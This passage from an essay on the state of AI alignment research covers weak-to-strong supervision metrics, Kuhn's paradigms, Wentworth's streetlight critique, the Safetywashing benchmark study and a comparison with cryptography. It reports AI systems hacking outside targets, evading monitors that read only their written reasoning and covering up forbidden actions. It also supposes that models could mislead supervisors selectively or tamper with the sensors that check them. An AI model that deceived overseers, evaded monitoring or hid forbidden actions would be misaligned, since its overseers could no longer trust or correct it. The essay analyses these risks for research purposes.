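Events since then have been less encouraging. Maxwell reports that after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged hacks by their own systems. Better audit scores had not ruled out serious misbehaviour elsewhere, even by systems whose actions people could reconstruct afterwards. *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), describes concerns that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour. If models keep getting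 harder to monitor, people may lose the ability to check them even before they are clearly superhuman. In its August safety report, Anthropic still rated the risk of catastrophic harm from AI doing research and development on its own as low, but with less confidence than before.

The results on what Leike calls "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test of success, may matter most for his plan. One example is deciding which research idea is worth pursuing. Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to improve people's ability to supervise such tasks and made little progress. Leike earlier told 80,000 Hours that he was optimistic partly because evaluating work is easier than producing it, including in alignment research. If that is not true of fuzzy tasks, people will have trouble checking an automated researcher's judgement even when they can follow its code. Leike suggests several ways around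 this problem, such as letting models try many ideas and repeating the most interesting results. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, so automated research may advance fastest on work that was already easiest to supervise.

Researchers can study part of the question today by having a weak supervisor train a stronger model. They measure the result with the "performance gap recovered":

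PGR = (score with weak supervision − supervisor's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − supervisor's score)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of questions right. A stronger model gets 80% when it learns from correct answers, and 75% when it learns from the supervisor's imperfect ones. The PGR is then 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. If the PGR stayed high as the gap between supervisor and model grew, that would be a reason to think people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. If it fell steadily, Hubinger's worry would look better founded.

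But researchers can calculate the PGR only when they have the correct answers, so they have to imitate the hard problem with tasks that people can already check. The model in such an experiment is also usually trying to answer correctly. A model that was trying to mislead its supervisor might do well on every question with a known answer and give misleading answers only to the others.

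## Does the lack of a settled definition hold the work back?

The lack of a settled definition holds back work that aims for a proof or a guarantee, but it has done little to slow experiments. It is harder to tell whether it also leads researchers to work on the wrong problems. Vague terms let people count almost any improvement as progress on safety, and there is evidence that they do. But much of the drift toward easier problems that critics complain about would probably happen under any definition, because easy problems produce results more reliably than hard ones.

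### Before the first paradigm

Alignment researchers often call their field "preparadigmatic", an idea from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. Kuhn thought that people in a mature science spend most of their time solving puzzles. As with a crossword, they know roughly what an answer should look like and have a reasonable chance of finding it. Before a science matures, rival schools work with different methods and assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, these schools argue so much over fundamentals that even a single school finds it hard to make progress. This period ends when one school solves the shared problems so impressively that members of the others join it.

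This describes alignment fairly well. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a timeline of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, distinguishes 18 research directions. Some merged into the mainstream and others faded, and money and research attention often arrived years apart. Kuhn would also expect Perrier's complaint that alignment results are hard to compare, which led to the call for control theory.

Kuhn thought that a science needs a model solution to mature, rather than an agreed definition. Examples are Newton's *Principia* and Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. A model solution suggests new puzzles and ways to approach them, and gives people a standard for judging later answers. In a passage quoted in *Normal Science and Rules*, Kuhn wrote that research can continue without explicit rules as long as scientists accept "the particular problem-solutions already achieved". Debates about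 rules are common before the first paradigm and return when a paradigm is in trouble. If he was right, people argue over what "alignment" means mostly because the field lacks a problem that everyone accepts as solved.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the nearest thing the field has to an accepted example of how to solve the control problem. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds they like more common. This method started a large research tradition. But it depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one, so people who worry about superintelligence do not accept it as an example of how to solve their problem.

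Even a widely accepted paradigm would not guarantee progress on the control problem. Kuhn thought that scientists who share a paradigm rarely question it, so a field could settle on puzzles that don't matter much for its original purpose.

### Looking under the streetlight

John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, wrote in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that he had hoped for years that the field would become paradigmatic, and that this hope was now "basically dead". In his view, something like a paradigm had formed, but around problems that are easy to work on. He compares most researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

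Wentworth partly attributes the drift to selection. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on getting an AI to reveal what it knows about things people cannot check. After a few months she understands why this is hard, realises she is making no progress and moves into policy. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. He gets some small results. Funders can see Bob's results but not whether those results will ever help anyone survive a superintelligence, so they keep paying him.

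Such selection can have a large effect even if newcomers don't prefer easy problems. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and that each year 80% of those on hard problems and 20% of those on easy ones give up. After two years, 2 people are still working on hard problems and 32 on easy ones.

He also thinks researchers flinch from hard problems. Carol, a third imaginary newcomer, notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She can't see how to begin working out what to do without trusting the sensors, so she goes back to an easier problem. Then she finds a justification, perhaps that near-term AI systems will solve the harder one. Jan Leike's plan for automated alignment research rests on a similar hope, but he has given detailed reasons for it. Wentworth says that someone who flinches will always find an excuse, which makes it too easy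 to dismiss reasons like Leike's as excuses.

Wentworth proposes recruiting people with about as much technical knowledge as a physics postdoc and letting them form a community largely separate from the present one. He blames the current situation mainly on university clubs that recruit ordinary science undergraduates. One respondent to his post disputed this with figures from MATS, a fellowship programme where only about 20% of recent fellows had been undergraduates and about half of those accepted were working professionals.

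A more serious objection is that theorists disagree about what the hard problems are. Wentworth does not argue for his own view in the post but refers readers to other essays, including one by Nate Soares. Soares describes a "hard bit" of alignment in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new situations but its good behaviour does not. A reply in the same discussion notes that Paul Christiano listed 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's list, and argues that researchers have probably wasted as much effort by persisting with doomed theories as by choosing easy problems.

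The missing definition does matter here, because if experts disagree about where the keys are, they cannot show that Bob is looking in the wrong place. But a definition would have done little to help Alice, who knew what she was trying to do and could not do it.

### When better AI counts as safer AI

A study of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, provides more direct evidence of misdirected work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) calls AI safety "poorly defined and inconsistently measured" and investigates whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything other than how capable a model is.

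They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of the 12 scores that varied most between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score. For each safety benchmark, they then ranked the models by capability score and by benchmark score, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, −100% means the reverse order, and a figure near zero means that the rankings are unrelated.

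| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attacks | −28.4% |
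| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability and the computing power used in training. A company could therefore train a larger model, get higher scores on those benchmarks and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". The larger model would probably also flatter its users more and know more about biological weapons.

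They suggest three reasons why it happens. People tend to treat anything from a safety team as safety research, companies want to look responsible, and applicants describe their work in terms that appeal to grantmakers. Warnings from a benchmark's creators don't always prevent misuse. For example, one set of questions about social bias was meant only as a comparison for a more revealing set, but Google DeepMind reported scores on it as a measure of safety.

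The study also shows how a precise definition can help. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which adds a penalty for poor calibration to a penalty for uncertainty. If a model gives a probability p and is right with exactly that probability, the second penalty is p(1 − p). This is 0.24 for a model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and 0.09 for one that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second gets a much better score because it is more accurate. In the study, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

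These results are a reason to distrust safety scores, but they don't show that half of safety research is worthless. If larger models really do make fewer factual errors, they are safer in that respect, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept this and argue that researchers should concentrate on problems that making models larger will not solve on its own. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test scored at random would also have a correlation near zero.

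With only 26 models, the figures are also imprecise. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as a low correlation, but a measured correlation of 40% could reflect a true one anywhere from about zero to 70%. Correlations can also change with newer models. The study found that scores on a test of deliberately tricky questions had come to track general ability, though the test may once have measured something distinct. Nobody seems to have repeated the whole study on 2026 models.

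Ren and colleagues go too far when they conclude that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research. The two alignment benchmarks they tested measure whether people like a chatbot's answers. Hardly anyone who fears an AI takeover would accept a high score on either as evidence that a takeover is unlikely. They also left out interpretability, the largest subject among safety papers at the leading conferences, because it had no well-established benchmarks.

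### Progress without a definition

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 research agenda, gave researchers problems to work on without settling what alignment is. In its examples, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess, or try a wet mop on an electrical socket while learning how to clean. Researchers can work on all of these problems without deciding whether an aligned AI should obey its owner or do what is right.

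The field grew quickly afterwards, but the agenda was probably only part of the reason, because most of the growth came after ChatGPT had made the subject famous. Still, the growth shows that many people can enter a field while its definition is unsettled.

It is less clear that researchers kept working on the problems that drew them to the field. One item on the 2016 agenda was scalable oversight, or how to supervise an AI when people cannot check all its work. Ren and colleagues found that two datasets common in this research, QuALITY and a set of graduate-level science questions, mostly measured general ability. They also observed that people increasingly used "scalable oversight" to describe methods for making models better at mathematics. A list of concrete tasks can get research started, but researchers can still move to a different task while keeping the original name.

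AI itself has advanced without a settled definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter found many competing definitions, but machines still became far more capable. Researchers could tell whether a chess program won or a translation made sense without knowing what intelligence was.

In the discussion of Wentworth's post, the AI safety researcher Leo Gao argued that Wentworth may be making the same mistake about today's alignment research that older specialists in language made about neural networks. They insisted that the networks learned only the surface of language and missed its essence, so building larger ones was not progress. This view became hard to defend as the networks kept improving. At the time, few researchers could tell which work was important, and the paper that described how performance improves with scale went almost unnoticed.

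Wentworth replied that he judges a piece of work by whether it would still be useful after other parts of the problem had changed in ways nobody can predict. He and Gao then found that they agreed about interpretability. Wentworth said interpretability might plausibly deal with the core problems if people had about ten times as much time as they seem to have.

Another reply quoted the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who defended deep learning in 2017 when a colleague compared it to alchemy. LeCun pointed out that the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay, argues similarly that nearly all progress in deep learning came from experiments and "dumb hacks", and that people will probably align AI the same way.

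These comparisons are good evidence that engineers can build useful things before they understand them, but weaker evidence that they can make those things safe on the first attempt. Steam boilers exploded for decades while people learned to build better ones. A bad telescope also produces a visibly blurred image, whereas a misaligned AI might behave perfectly until it no longer needed to.

### The example of cryptography

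Cryptographers used to judge ciphers much as developers now judge AI models. Somebody proposed a cipher, others tried to break it, and people trusted the ciphers that survived. Claude Shannon had defined perfect secrecy in the 1940s, but it requires a secret key at least as long as the message, which is usually impractical.

In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published a definition of security that practical ciphers could meet. In an equivalent version, an attacker chooses two messages, receives the encrypted form of one of them and has to guess which it is. The cipher is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can do noticeably better than tossing a coin.

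Basic RSA, a cipher from 1977, fails this test. It always encrypts the same message in the same way, using a key that anyone can look up. An attacker who knows that a message is either "buy" or "sell" can encrypt both words and see which result matches. Goldwasser and Micali designed a cipher that used randomness, and proved that anyone who could break it could also solve a problem in number theory that mathematicians think is very hard. To prove this, they first had to define what it meant to break the cipher.

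Cryptographers' definition of security did not at first cover everything an attacker might do. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that attackers could work out secret keys by measuring how long a computer took to use them. Proofs about a cipher's mathematics gave no protection against this, because they left out the computer's timing. Cryptographers have since extended their definitions to cover more kinds of attack.

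The control problem resembles cryptography because there may be an opponent. A cipher that looks like gibberish to its inventor may be easy for someone cleverer to read. Similarly, an AI that passes every test its developers thought of might still find a way round their safeguards. Chess programs and translation software don't try to fool the people who test them, so AI researchers could learn a lot about capability without defining it.

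But a definition is much harder to write for AI. Cryptographers choose every step of a cipher, and can describe the attacker as a program with limited time and access to certain messages. Nobody chooses the numbers in a neural network, and a superintelligence could also attack by deceiving its operators or by using a physical effect they don't know about. Researchers who want to control such a system need definitions as much as cryptographers did, but people understand it far less well than a cipher.

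### Where newcomers are sent

Fellowship projects provide some evidence of which problems the field now favours. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) collected projects from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labelled each by its research themes. Garg regards each project as an experienced researcher's bet on what the next generation should learn.

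SPAR alone offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. *SPAR Spring 2026* lists about 58 under alignment, evaluations and control, about 45 under policy and governance, about 21 under security, 18 under interpretability, 11 under biosecurity, 7 under the philosophy of AI and 6 under the welfare of AI systems. These add up to about 166, so some projects must belong to more than one category.

Work to clarify what the control problem is seems most likely to be found among the seven philosophy projects, about 5% of the total. Theory has no category of its own, although the largest category may include some. By one estimate, more than 80% of full-time technical safety researchers do experiments. Someone replying to Wentworth noted that BlueDot's introductory course had dropped its module on agent foundations.

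Short programmes suit experiments better than theory. Einstein took about ten years to get from his first idea to special relativity, but a fellow who spent three months confused would have nothing to show the next funder. One participant in the discussion, who defended MATS, agreed that fellows should not have to write competitive grant applications so early in their careers, and wanted some to have a year or two to explore. *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* argues that training also favours research in general over other jobs, although there is broad agreement that other careers in the field are more neglected.

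Established teams have moved towards shorter projects too, even in interpretability, the subject Wentworth had hopes for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had shifted away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks and towards problems on which it could measure progress by experiment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, whose team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how a network works. It now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

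Wentworth could see this as more searching under the streetlight, but Lindsey's reasons have little to do with which problems are easy. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss misbehaviour. AI systems have also attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody has to find out why. If dangerous systems are only a few years away, a team might sensibly choose these problems even if it agreed with Wentworth about which are hardest.

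### What needs a definition

Most work that finds and fixes failures doesn't need a definition of control. Anthropic's team, for example, can investigate a cover-up without one, because everyone involved can see that something went wrong. Researchers do need to define what they are measuring, as the two ways of scoring calibration show, but each experiment can have its own definition.

Nobody can prove that an AI is "under control" until the phrase has an exact meaning, but researchers could prove narrower claims without settling it. For example, they could use existing definitions from computer security to prove that a program cannot alter the log of its own actions. Several such proofs would not solve the control problem, but they would remain useful if people later changed their minds about it.

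Rules and guarantees need definitions that a company cannot stretch. A rule requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety research would achieve little if they could count work on improving a model's mathematics as scalable oversight. But a legal definition can leave out part of the idea of safety and still work if companies and regulators can both tell when the rule has been broken, just as a speed limit works despite being a crude measure of safe driving.

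A definition matters most when people have to decide whether they have done enough. Capabilities researchers never have to decide this, since they can always make the next model a little better, but anyone who proposes to switch on a superintelligence has to claim that the control problem is solved, or at least solved well enough. Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company who meets two experts with different theories of the danger and adopts the theory more compatible with winning the race. Without an agreed standard, each company can choose a definition of success that its own system already meets, and outsiders will find it hard to show that it is wrong.
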